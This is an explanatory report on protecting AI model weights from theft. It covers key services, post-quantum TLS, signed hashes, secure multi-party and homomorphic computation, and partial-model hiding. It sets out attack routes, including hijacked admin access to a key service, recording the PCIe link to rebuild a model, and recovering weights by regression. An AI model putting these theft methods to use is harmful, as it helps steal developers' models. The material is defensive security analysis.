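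*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, points out that a thief no longer needs to know a key, only to have permission to use the key service. If the developer keeps the encrypted weights and the key service in the same cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can find the weights, add themselves to the list of permitted users and ask the service to decrypt the data key.

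A developer can prevent this by running its own key service on a separate machine, but it then has to secure that machine and its connection to the server. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging every use of the key service and keeping it offline except when a server needs to load the weights. The developer could also split the data key into shares so that no single administrator can release it.

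Encrypting the weights doesn't protect unencrypted copies that already exist. The paper therefore advises developers to destroy the unencrypted weights once the encrypted version is ready, and warns that insecure backups can defeat the protection encryption provides.

### What an interceptor gets from each link

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the server proves its identity and the two machines agree on a new key for their traffic. The weights are already encrypted, so TLS gives them a second layer of protection. It also hides the credentials the machines use to reach the storage. TLS matters most on the connection to the key service, where it may be the only protection for the data key.

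| Link | What an interceptor gets without TLS | What an interceptor gets with TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster to storage | Encrypted weights and a credential for the storage | Unreadable data, its size and the time of transfer |
| Storage to rented server | Encrypted weights and a credential for the storage | Unreadable data, its size and the time of transfer |
| Key service to rented server | The data key | Unreadable data, its size and the time of transfer |
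| Server memory to GPU | The weights, on an ordinary server | Does not apply, because TLS does not cover this link |

A proxy that decrypts traffic between the server and the key service could still read the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design avoids this by having the server's hardware sign a temporary public key. The key service encrypts the data key with that public key, so only the program holding the matching private key can read it.

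A one-terabyte file of weights is eight trillion bits, so sending it over a ten-gigabit-per-second link takes 800 seconds, or just over 13 minutes. An interceptor who wants the whole file has to record the entire transfer.

### Detecting a substituted file

An attacker who can't read the weights may still be able to replace them, for example with a version that gives harmful answers to certain questions. A hash check detects this, unless the developer stores the correct hash beside the file, where the attacker can replace it too.

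The developer can prevent this by signing the hash. For a large model, the developer should divide the file into parts, say a thousand parts of one gigabyte each, and sign a list of their hashes, which is only 32 kilobytes long. The server checks the signature with the developer's public key, then checks each part as it arrives and downloads it again only if its hash is wrong. The signed list should also contain the model's version number, and the server needs to know which version to expect. Otherwise, an attacker could supply an old model with a valid signature.

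Many encryption methods also detect changes to a file, but anyone with the data key can encrypt a different file that passes the check. They can't forge the developer's signature without the private signing key.

Hashing or signing the weights does not conceal them. A thief who copies a signed but unencrypted file can read the weights and also has proof that they are genuine.

A substituted program can be a greater threat to secrecy than a substituted weight file. The program that loads the model has access to the decrypted weights, so a malicious version could send them to an attacker while still answering customers correctly. The developer therefore has to sign that program as well and protect the computers that build it. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic cites a 2016 security talk about tools for building programs that run in protected hardware. Developers were downloading the tools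 over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have inserted malicious code. The paper recommends letting the parties involved inspect the loading program's source code and build it themselves to check that they get the same file.

### Recording traffic now and decrypting it later

An interceptor who can't read TLS traffic today can store it until better computers are available. In the TLS handshake, one machine usually picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup>, the other picks *b* and sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup>, and both compute the key *g*<sup>*ab*</sup>. A large quantum computer could work out *a* from a recording of *g*<sup>*a*</sup> and then compute the same key.

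*Automatic Key Exchange*, by Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit of Cloudflare, says that somebody is already making such recordings. This is plausible but hard to check, because a tapped line leaves few traces. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for websites, wants to finish its own preparations by 2029. Some experts think quantum computers could break today's methods by then.

Envelope encryption gives the weights some protection against an attacker who records the transfer and later breaks its handshake with a quantum computer. Ristic (2026), in *Post-quantum key establishment, ten years later*, notes that quantum computers threaten key exchange far more than data encryption. After breaking the handshake between the storage and the server, the attacker would find the weights still encrypted with the data key, and would also need a recording of the connection that carried that key. The developer therefore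 most urgently needs to protect the connection to the key service, even though it carries almost no data.

### Hybrid key exchange

Cryptographers have developed ML-KEM to replace the vulnerable part of the handshake, and they believe quantum computers can't break it. The client sends a public key, and the server uses it to encrypt a random value. Both sides derive a shared secret from that value.

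ML-KEM is fairly new, so most systems combine it with the older method. *RFC 10024*, published by Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues in August 2026, is an internet standard for three such combinations. In the most widely used one, the two machines run both methods in the same handshake, and each method gives them a 32-byte secret. They join the two secrets and derive the encryption keys from the combined 64 bytes. An attacker who breaks only one method still lacks 32 of those bytes, which is too many to guess.

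Ristic gives an example of why cryptographers don't rely on new methods alone. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested hybrids that used other candidates, including SIKE, which researchers broke about three years later. A connection that combined SIKE with the older method would have been no less secure than one that used the older method alone. The US National Security Agency nevertheless prefers ML-KEM on its own, which has caused a long dispute among the people who write the TLS standards.

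In the hybrid key exchange, the client sends 1,216 bytes and the server sends 1,120, compared with 32 bytes each in the older method. The extra data slightly delays short website visits but makes no practical difference to a terabyte transfer.

According to Cloudflare, the share of its visitors' traffic that used quantum-resistant key exchange grew from under 3 percent at the start of 2024 to over 60 percent in February 2026. Ristic reported about 71 percent in August. Ahmad and colleagues found that only 12.8 percent of the servers behind Cloudflare supported it, up from 0.5 percent in 2023. All the major browsers now support the hybrid method, while companies upgrade their servers on their own schedules.

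Weights travel between servers, so the lower figure is more relevant, though it describes websites rather than AI developers' private networks. A developer usually controls both ends of the transfer, and current versions of the main TLS software support the hybrid method. But some servers that support it will still accept the older method if the client offers that first. A developer who wants to be sure that transfers use the hybrid method has to turn the older one off.

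Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that if both methods in the hybrid exchange take their random numbers from the same faulty generator, a flaw exposed through one can also weaken the other. The exchange also doesn't stop an attacker with a quantum computer from forging a server's certificate and impersonating the server. That attack only works on live connections, so developers have more time to prepare for it.

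### How long the weights need to stay secret

A recording of encrypted weights is a threat only if the weights are still worth having when someone can decrypt it. One view is that they soon won't be, because better models will have replaced them. OpenAI's recent models give this view some support. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an outside test in which Astra solved 86 of 226 problems in finding and exploiting software flaws, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. A customer who needs this work would have little reason to pay for Sol if Astra were available at a similar price.

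The opposing view is that a dangerous capability remains dangerous after a better model appears. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so ten years later. Cyber capabilities may become less dangerous over time, as defenders use newer models to find and fix the flaws an old one could exploit. But many organisations are slow to update their software, and an old model could still attack them.

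If quantum computers that can decrypt recorded traffic arrive by 2029, weights recorded in late 2026 would be only about three years old and may still have commercial value. Models with dangerous capabilities could still be dangerous after their commercial value is gone. Hybrid key exchange adds only about two kilobytes to each new connection, so a developer gains little by relying on its weights becoming worthless before they can be decrypted.

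### What developers say they do

Encryption doesn't stop an employee who has permission to decrypt the weights. Developers also limit who can get that permission, though most public information about these limits comes from the developers themselves.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter security for its most capable model at the time. It described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One is two-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve an employee's access to the weights. Another allows only approved programs to run on employees' computers, which makes it harder to install software that copies files. Anthropic also said it had set "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In the accompanying report, Anthropic acknowledged that the first version of these protections would almost certainly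 not be perfect.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was still implementing stronger protection and encryption for model weights. It had also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Many of the paused tasks were still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it listed encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, the saved versions of its weights, among the safeguards already in use.

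| Measure | Company | Status in its own documents |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve access to weights | Anthropic | In force, May 2025 |
| Only approved programs run on employees' computers | Anthropic | In force, May 2025 |
| Limits on outgoing data | Anthropic | In force in a preliminary form, May 2025 |
| Encrypted checkpoints and tighter access | OpenAI | Under way in August 2026, in force by September |
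| Weights encrypted up to the accelerator | OpenAI | Research aim, 2024 |
| Weights encrypted up to the accelerator | Anthropic, with Pattern Labs | Published design, June 2025 |

A server can decrypt a checkpoint in its ordinary memory before sending the weights to the accelerator, so encrypting checkpoints does not ensure that weights stay encrypted all the way there. In 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* described protection inside the accelerator as promising but in need of research and investment. The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic gives design principles for building such a system but does not describe how Anthropic runs its own servers.

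Two-person approval works when a person requests the weights, but a server that restarts overnight has to load them without waiting for two engineers. The developer has to give that server standing permission, so the approval rule also needs to cover any change to the server's software. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes a rule of this kind, which requires several people to approve code before it is deployed.

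### Reading a model from the link to the GPU

On an ordinary server, the weights travel unencrypted from main memory to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's main processor and devices such as graphics cards. Someone who can open the server can attach a recorder to this link.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, showed that such a recording can be enough to copy a model. In their scenario, a company installs its model in equipment it sells, such as surveillance devices or self-driving cars. The main processor and the GPU are each well protected, but the customer can open the machine and record the unencrypted traffic between them. The researchers recorded this traffic with a commercial instrument made for testing PCIe hardware.

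The recording did not contain a clean copy of the weight file. Only 1 to 2 percent of the packets were useful, many packets were out of order, and NVIDIA had not published the format of the GPU's commands. The traffic also did not directly identify the type of each layer (a successive stage of the network's calculation).

The researchers first ran models whose design they knew and studied the resulting traffic. The GPU runs a different small program for each type of layer, so they could build a catalogue that matched programs to layers. They then recorded the traffic from an unknown model while it processed a single image. After sorting the packets and discarding the irrelevant ones, they used the catalogue to identify the layers and find each layer's weights.

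They tested this on three consumer NVIDIA graphics cards with three small image classifiers. Reconstructing a model took 5 to 17 minutes. Every copy was exactly as accurate as the original on 10,000 test images. For one model, that accuracy was 93.59 percent. The copies lacked only some layers that are used only during training.

The recorder could store four gigabytes of traffic in each direction. This was slightly too little even for a model of about 500 megabytes, because the GPU's commands and other data take up far more space than the weights. If a one-terabyte model were split evenly across eight GPUs, each would receive 125 gigabytes of weights, and the attacker would have to record all eight links. Zhu and colleagues expected that larger recorders or repeated partial recordings would overcome the limit, but did not demonstrate this. Their experiment shows that the link can reveal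 a whole model, but does not establish how difficult the attack would be against a large language model.

A language model's weights usually cross the link to the GPU once, when the server starts, and then stay in the GPU's memory. Someone who attaches a recorder to the link later would miss them until the next restart.

Zhu and colleagues listed encrypting the link as a possible defence, but the GPUs of the time couldn't do it. NVIDIA's newer Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a confidential computing mode that encrypts this traffic. According to Jain and colleagues, most operators leave the mode off, partly because it slows responses by roughly 10 to 20 percent. They propose a rival defence that rearranges the weights in memory, so they have a reason to stress the mode's drawbacks. Even with the mode on, the weights are in plaintext in the GPU's memory once they arrive, because decrypting them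 for every token would take too long.

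## Computing on weights that stay divided or encrypted

A developer can keep readable weights out of a GPU's memory by dividing them among several servers, which run the model together without reassembling the weights. This is a form of secure multi-party computation. Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. Researchers have run language models with billions of weights using each method, but generating a single token usually took between half a minute and a quarter of an hour. Many of these systems also leave the weights readable on the provider's server, because their designers mainly wanted to hide the customer's prompt.

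### One neuron on two servers

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. If a neuron has one input and the weight 7, the developer can split the weight into 12 and −5, which add up to 7, and give 12 to server A and −5 to server B. The two pieces are called additive shares. Real systems choose one share at random and do all the arithmetic modulo a large number, often 2<sup>64</sup>, so a single share reveals nothing about the weight.

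If the input is 3, A computes 3 · 12 = 36 and B computes 3 · (−5) = −15. These add up to 21, which is 3 · 7. The servers don't have to exchange anything, because multiplying by a known number is a linear operation, like the steps in signing with a divided key.

The servers then apply the function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. It should therefore leave 21 unchanged. But if each server applies it to its own share, A keeps 36, B replaces −15 with 0, and the shares now add up to 36. A can't determine from its 36 whether the total is positive, since B's share could equally be −57. The servers need a joint protocol that gives them new shares of the right answer.

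The servers have to keep the results divided from one layer to the next, even if the prompt is not secret, because adding up their shares would expose the weights. Anyone who knows that the input was 3 and the total was 21 can work out that the weight is 7. A real neuron has thousands of weights, but someone who sees the totals for enough different inputs can solve for all of them.

### Multiplying two divided numbers

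From the second layer on, the servers have to multiply divided weights by divided inputs. If A has 10 and B has −7 as shares of the input 3, the product is (12 − 5) · (10 − 7), which includes the terms 12 · (−7) and −5 · 10. Neither server can compute these terms alone, because each has only one of the two factors.

*SecureRouter* (2026) describes the standard solution, a Beaver triple. Before the request arrives, the servers receive shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, *c*. In this example, *a* is 4, *b* is 6 and *c* is 24.

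| | Server A | Server B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight *w* | 12 | −5 | 7 |
| Input *x* | 10 | −7 | 3 |
| *a* | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| *b* | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| *c* | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| *w* − *a* | 11 | −8 | 3 |
| *x* − *b* | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| Share of the product | 32 | −11 | 21 |

The servers exchange their shares of *w* − *a* and *x* − *b*, so both learn the sums 3 and −3. These reveal nothing about the weight or the input, because neither server knows *a* or *b*. The product *wx* equals

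*c* + (*w* − *a*) · *b* + (*x* − *b*) · *a* + (*w* − *a*) · (*x* − *b*).

Each server computes the first three terms from its own shares, and A adds the last one. A gets 20 + 3 · 8 − 3 · 1 − 9 = 32, and B gets 4 − 3 · 2 − 3 · 3 = −11.

Every new input needs a new *b* and *c*, or the exchanged differences would reveal how far apart two inputs are. The weights stay the same, so the servers can exchange *w* − *a* once, when they load the model. If a separate dealer produces the triples, it must not collude with either server, because it knows *a* and could calculate the weight from *w* − *a*.

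Three servers can multiply shared values without triples. In replicated secret sharing, each weight is the sum of three parts and each server holds two of them, so for every cross term at least one server has both factors. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) notes that the amount of data the servers exchange is then proportional only to the number of outputs. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, but each server adds up its products first and sends only 10,000 results.

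The shares also take more memory than the original weights. A model with a trillion weights fills one terabyte at 8 bits per weight. Each server's share, at 64 bits per number, fills eight terabytes, and with replicated sharing each server stores sixteen terabytes.

### Finding out whether a hidden number is negative

To apply ReLU, the servers need to know whether a number is negative without seeing the number. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, use a technique called function secret sharing. For ReLU, it works roughly like this:

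1. A dealer picks a random number *r*, gives each server a share of it, and gives each server a key. The comparison, adjusted for *r*, is hidden in the two keys.
2. The servers reveal *x* + *r*, which looks random.
3. Each server evaluates its key on *x* + *r* and gets one bit. Combining the two bits by XOR would show whether *x* is negative, but neither bit shows it alone.
4. The servers use more prepared random numbers to multiply *x* by 0 or 1, depending on the hidden bit, and end up with shares of the result.

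Each comparison uses up its own random number and keys, so the dealer must supply a lot of data. BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, takes up 0.22 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The keys for running it once on 128 tokens took up 13.7 gigabytes.

### What a transformer layer requires

Language models are transformers, networks made of many similar layers. A layer involves several kinds of calculation:

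| Step | What the layer computes | What makes it costly on shares |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products with the weights | Weighted sums of the inputs | Multiplying two divided numbers |
| Attention products | Products of values that all depend on the prompt | Multiplying two divided numbers |
| Softmax | Proportions that add up to 1 | Exponentials, a maximum and a division |
| Normalisation | Values scaled to a standard range | A division by a square root |
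| Activation | ReLU or a smoother function such as GELU | Comparisons and approximating polynomials |

Rescaling adds further work. The servers store fractions as whole numbers, for example 1.5 as 1.5 · 4,096 = 6,144. The product of two such numbers contains the factor 4,096 twice, so the servers have to remove it once. They do this by dropping digits, and dropping digits from a divided number is not a linear operation.

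On an ordinary chip, matrix multiplication takes most of the time. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems and found that with cryptography, non-linear steps usually take most of the time instead. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee, Li and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that in systems with three servers or a dealer, non-linear steps took more than 88 percent of the time and communication for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Multiplication can still take most of the time when two parties work without a helper, as in BumbleBee, where it took up to 95 percent.

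Non-linear steps also require many rounds of messages. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) estimates that a small model for predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein would need 1,727 rounds if the servers compared values bit by bit. With a delay of 100 milliseconds per round, they would spend nearly three minutes waiting. Function secret sharing would reduce this to 90 rounds, or nine seconds.

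### Who can read the weights

Das and colleagues classify 49 of the 62 systems as protecting both the customer's input and the model. But in the common two-party arrangement, the provider's server holds the weights in plaintext, and they are hidden only from the customer. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that the provider has to run the protocol itself. An ordinary online service doesn't send its weights to customers either, so a two-party protocol gives the developer no extra protection against an intruder on its server. The customer benefits because the provider can't read the prompt.

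Some systems don't try to hide the weights. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a system that lets a customer run Llama 2-70B on somebody else's computer while storing only 179 megabytes, instead of the model's 140 gigabytes. Meta has published that model's weights, so only the prompt needs protection. Ma and colleagues also treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise.

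The developer has to divide the weights among outside servers to hide them from the machines that run the model. PUMA, a three-server system from 2023, works this way. The drug study shows how much more data the servers may have to send as a result. With function secret sharing, they would each send 41.5 megabytes per prediction if the drug, the protein and the weights were all secret. They sent half a megabyte when only the drug was secret, although part of the reduction came from redesigning the model.

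Anyone who controls both servers in a two-server system can recover the model by adding the shares. With replicated sharing among three servers, controlling any two is enough. As with divided passwords, the developer can place the servers at different companies, but every exchange between them then crosses a slower network.

The security proofs also depend on how a corrupt server behaves. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. A malicious server may send false values. For example, it could add a chosen amount to its share just before a comparison and learn something about the hidden number from whether the final answer changes. Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 systems assume honest-but-curious servers, and only four allow for malicious ones. The honest-but-curious assumption is a poor fit for protecting weights, because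 an intruder who has taken over a server has no reason to follow the protocol.

Systems that protect against malicious servers are getting faster. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-server system that divides both the prompt and the weights and tolerates one malicious server. The system ran 3.4 to 5.3 times faster than earlier ones with the same protection. In tests on BERT and GPT-2, it also matched or beat several systems that assume honest-but-curious servers, though these comparisons exclude preparation done before a request arrives.

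*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the extra communication needed when servers are added. In earlier maliciously secure systems, communication for non-linear steps grew with the square of the number of servers, so going from three servers to twelve required sixteen times as much. With SMASH, the same change requires only four times as much. This could make collusion harder, because it would be more practical for a developer to spread the weights over more companies. SMASH ran up to 18.9 times faster than other general frameworks and at best needed less than a hundredth of the communication. But those frameworks were very slow on large models, so SMASH may still be too slow for them.

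### Revealing shuffled numbers

*Fission* (Ugurbil, Mouris and colleagues, 2025) avoids the resource-intensive protocols for non-linear steps. One group of servers computes the matrix products on shares, shuffles the results and reveals parts of them to a second group, the evaluators. The evaluators apply the non-linear function to these readable numbers, divide the results into shares and send them back. The first group then restores the original order. This is meant to hide the prompt from the provider and the model from the customer.

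Nillion, the company behind Fission, says Fission ran three to eight times faster than CrypTen, an older framework, on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. But Fission's evaluators see real intermediate values, and shuffling may not disguise them well enough. *Hidden No More* (2025) describes an attack on users' prompts that worked against several defences based on shuffling or added noise. Das and colleagues cite a 2026 attack that recovered weights from a system protected by shuffling.

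### Calculating with encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a server multiply numbers it can't read. In a toy version, the secret key is 1,000,003. To encrypt a number below 100, the developer adds a small random multiple of 100, called the noise, and a random multiple of the key. The weight 7 becomes 7 + 200 + 5 · 1,000,003 = 5,000,222, and the input 3 becomes 3 + 100 + 4 · 1,000,003 = 4,000,115. The server multiplies these two numbers without knowing the key. The developer divides the product by the key and keeps the remainder, which is 207 · 103 = 21,321. The last two digits are the answer, 21.

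The noise limits how often the server can do this. If it multiplies the result by the encrypted 3 again, the right answer is 63. But 21,321 · 103 is 2,196,063, which is larger than the key. The remainder is 196,057, so the developer reads off 57. Addition increases the noise much more slowly than multiplication.

Real schemes have the same problem, though they tolerate far more noise. *Agentic Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a type of scheme that supports only a fixed number of successive operations, which the user must choose in advance. A deep network exceeds this limit. The server can then refresh the encrypted numbers by bootstrapping, which reduces the noise without revealing the numbers but takes a lot of computation.

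In most homomorphic systems, the customer encrypts the prompt and keeps the key, while the server uses readable weights. A developer who wants to hide the weights from the server has to encrypt them instead and decide who holds the key. If customers hold it, any customer who gets the encrypted file can decrypt the whole model. If the developer holds it, one of the developer's machines has to decrypt every answer. That machine does little work and can be well protected, but it must stay online and can read the answers.

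*SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) divides the decryption key among several servers, so the servers could read the weights only if they all colluded.

Encoded weights also take up a lot of memory. *AEGIS* (2026) puts the encoded weights of BERT-base at more than 700 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens, plus 110 gigabytes for the encrypted intermediate values. The server can read these weights but has converted them into the form the calculation needs. Encrypting them would roughly double their size, because an encrypted value usually consists of two such encoded objects.

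Some designers avoid bootstrapping by having the customer decrypt intermediate results and encrypt them again. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) tested this on a 12-layer model of DNA sequences and warns that it can expose the weights. A customer who sees each segment's inputs and outputs can recover its weights by ordinary regression. In the simplest case, an input of 3 and an output of 21 give a weight of 7.

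### Measured times

The table below compares some published results with ordinary inference. Das and colleagues collected the figures for SIGMA, PUMA, BumbleBee and NEXUS. The plaintext time comes from *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025), and the last row comes from *CipherGenome* (2026), which encrypts part of another DNA model. A pass is one run of the model, which produces one token in a text generator.

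| System | Model size | Hardware and network | Time | Data exchanged | Weights hidden from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 70 billion | Four H100 GPUs | 0.019 s per token | None between parties | The customer |
| PUMA (2023) | 7 billion | Three servers, 20 Gb/s | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB | The customer and each single server |
| SIGMA (2024) | 7–13 billion | GPUs, with a dealer | 23–38 s per pass, without preparation | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | The customer |
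| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 billion | Ordinary processors | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB | The customer |
| NEXUS (2025) | 8 billion | Four A100 GPUs | 52 s per token in batches of 32 | Not listed | The customer |
| FuseFSS (2026) | 1.3 billion | Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, no network delay | 5.1 s per 128-token pass | 3.9 GB, plus 66 GB of keys | Nobody |
| Genomic model (2026) | 12 layers | One A100-class GPU, no network | 1.86 h per 103-token example | Not measured | The customer, in part |
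| CipherGenome (2026) | 29 GB of encrypted-layer weights | Two H100 GPUs | 6.85 s per 1,024 tokens | 8.94 MB per token | The customer, perhaps only in part |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems. Das and colleagues found directly comparable results for only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among their 62 systems. NEXUS takes 52 seconds per token only if 32 requests share the work, and Das and colleagues estimate about 28 minutes per token for a single request. Sources also give different times for the same system. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) lists BumbleBee at about eight minutes per token, not fourteen. The same paper puts the slowdown from protected hardware at under 7 percent.

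SIGMA's time doesn't include delivering its keys. Sending the 255 gigabytes of keys over a ten-gigabit connection would take more than three minutes, much longer than the calculation itself. CipherGenome is fast because the customer's computer does the non-linear steps on readable numbers, which may expose weights in the way the genomic study describes.

Most of these systems run much more slowly on a slow network. *Comet* (2025) measured multi-party computation with two models of about seven billion weights over a five-gigabit connection. Producing 16 tokens from a 512-token prompt took more than an hour, and communication accounted for over 90 percent of that time. Small models are already practical for some uses. Ma and colleagues calculated that BERT-base would process 128 tokens in 3.4 seconds over a fast local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower long-distance one.

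In 2024, SIGMA ran a 13-billion-weight dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with full cryptographic protection. No work in the review had run a larger dense model with full protection by July 2026. FLUTE ran a 70-billion-weight model but encrypted only part of it.

### Approximation and retraining

Non-linear functions take so much time that many designers replace them with simpler ones. A quadratic, for example, needs only multiplication and addition. It can follow ReLU closely near zero, but it rises for large negative inputs, where ReLU gives zero. Cheng and colleagues report that MPCFormer, which uses quadratics, lost more than 5 percent in accuracy. Its designers made up for this by retraining the model with the new functions.

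Cheng and colleagues consider retraining unrealistic in many privacy-sensitive settings because it requires plaintext data. This is less of a problem for a developer protecting its own model, who has the data and the weights. The developer would still have to pay for retraining and test the model again, since most published accuracy figures come from small models.

Looking up the function's values in a table is more accurate. A table of reciprocals for every 32-bit number would need more than four billion entries. Mosformer first scales the number into a narrow range, which reduces the table to fewer than 4,096 entries. Its accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the original model's without retraining.

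Rathee and colleagues used retraining to reduce secret computation. Their system, MARILL, starts from a model with public weights and hides only what the developer adds. In one version, the developer retrains only the last layers, and the customer runs the earlier ones in plaintext. If a quarter of the layers are secret, the cryptographic work falls to a quarter. In another, the developer leaves a public weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two much narrower secret matrices. With 3,200 inputs and outputs and a width of 64, this takes 25 times fewer secret multiplications. A third change merges parts of the attention step so that it needs fewer softmax calculations.

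Together, these changes made inference 3.6 to 11.3 times faster, and the models typically kept more than 90 percent of the performance of ordinary retraining. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) applies homomorphic encryption to the same kind of narrow matrices and reports 1.61 seconds per token when processing 1,000 tokens together. Both methods save time by making most of the weights public, so neither helps a developer who has trained a model from scratch and wants to keep all of it secret.

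### An estimate for a model with a trillion weights

Das and colleagues projected the measurements to models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights. The right-hand column extends their trends to a model with a trillion weights, all used for every token. It is a rough estimate for a model about 77 times larger than any dense model tested with full protection.

| System | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) | One trillion (estimated) |
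|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, without preparation | 115 s per token | 384 s | 12 min |
| PUMA | 27 min per token | 2.6 h | 6.4 h |
| BumbleBee | 2.3 h per token | 13 h | 32 h |

If an ordinary server produces a 500-token answer in ten seconds, SIGMA would need about four days (roughly 36,000 times as long) and PUMA more than four months (over a million times as long). Of the two, only PUMA hides the weights from the servers. SIGMA's dealer would also have to deliver about nine terabytes of new keys for every token, which would take more than two hours over a ten-gigabit connection.

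The projections are less certain the further they go beyond the measurements. Das and colleagues predicted SIGMA's time for a model with 13 billion weights from its times for smaller models, and their prediction was within 7.7 percent of the actual time. But a larger model may run out of memory or need different encryption settings, in which case the trend would no longer hold.

If the model uses only a twentieth of its weights for each token, PUMA's estimate falls to about 20 minutes per token. The servers would also have to hide which weights they were using, because the choice depends on the prompt and on the weights used to select them. They could calculate with all the weights every time and discard most of the results, but that would remove the speedup. CryptoMoE, the largest such system in the review, avoids this and runs a model with 16.4 billion weights, using about 2.8 billion per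 token.

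## Keeping back or disguising part of a model

Computing on divided or encrypted weights causes long delays, so some methods hide only a small part of a model and run the rest on ordinary chips. Others leave all the weights readable but rearrange them so that a stolen copy doesn't work. The protection depends on how much data, computing power and training a thief would need to restore the model.

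### SLIP: keeping back the largest components

In *SLIP*, Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), mostly Microsoft researchers, split a language model between two machines. One is secure but expensive to run. The other, such as a rented server or a customer's laptop, is cheap, but the researchers assume that an attacker controls it completely.

The weights of a layer form a matrix, which is a table of numbers. A standard technique called singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, or components, ordered by size. In trained language models, a few components are much larger than the others. The secure machine keeps these and sends the remainder to the exposed machine. In this example, a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the secure machine keeps one component:

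| | Whole matrix | Secure machine | Exposed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 6, 4 | 5, 5 | 1, −1 |
| Second row | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | −1, 1 |
| Outputs for the inputs 3 and 1 | 22, 18 | 20, 20 | 2, −2 |

The secure machine has little to compute because each component is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 50 components take about 410,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the whole matrix.

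If the exposed machine saw the layer's real inputs and outputs, it could solve for the missing weights. The secure machine therefore masks the inputs with random numbers:

1. Before the request arrives, the secure machine picks a random mask, say 4 and 7. It calculates what the exposed matrix would make of this mask, which is −3 and 3.
2. It adds the mask to the inputs 3 and 1, and sends 7 and 8.
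3. The exposed machine multiplies these by its matrix and returns −1 and 1.
4. The secure machine subtracts −3 and 3, which leaves 2 and −2. It adds its own 20 and 20 to get 22 and 18, and then applies the layer's non-linear function.

Real masks are random numbers modulo a large prime, so the masked inputs look random too. The masks cancel exactly, so splitting the model does not reduce its accuracy.

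### How fast SLIP would be

Refael and colleagues calculated SLIP's speed but did not measure it. For a simplified version of Llama 2 with a 32-token input, they calculated a total time of 222 milliseconds. The exposed machine took 150 of these, the network 71, and the secure machine, which did 1.5 percent of the operations, less than one.

The network figure doesn't fit the paper's own assumptions. The design splits 70 of the model's 224 matrices, and the machines exchange data at each one. A single transfer carries 4,096 four-byte numbers for each of 32 tokens, or about half a megabyte, so 141 transfers add up to 74 megabytes. At the assumed 25 megabytes per second, this takes about three seconds. The paper's calculation also includes the 35-millisecond network delay only once, but 70 exchanges in a row would add about 2.5 seconds. A fast connection inside a data centre would shorten both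 the transfer time and the delay.

The 1.5 percent figure also leaves out most of the work of preparing masks. For each mask, the secure machine has to do the same multiplication as the exposed machine, and it can use the mask only once. With 70 of 224 equally large matrices, this comes to 31 percent of the model's work, although the secure machine can do it in advance. The speed estimate seems to avoid this work by mixing each mask from 50 prepared ones. But the security proof requires the masks to be independent of each other, and after more than 50 tokens they no longer would be.

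### Attempts to restore the missing components

Refael and colleagues first tested how badly Llama 2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small perform without their largest components. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing fewer than ten components from one type of matrix in a single block of layers could raise perplexity from about 10 to several thousand.

They then tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2 by fine-tuning it, or training it further. They made ten passes through Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, using LoRA, a method that trains only narrow added matrices. The model stayed unusable when the exposed machine did 92 to 97.5 percent of the computation, but became easier to repair when more of the model was exposed. This shows that an attack with little data and training fails, but not how much more of either a determined thief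 would need.

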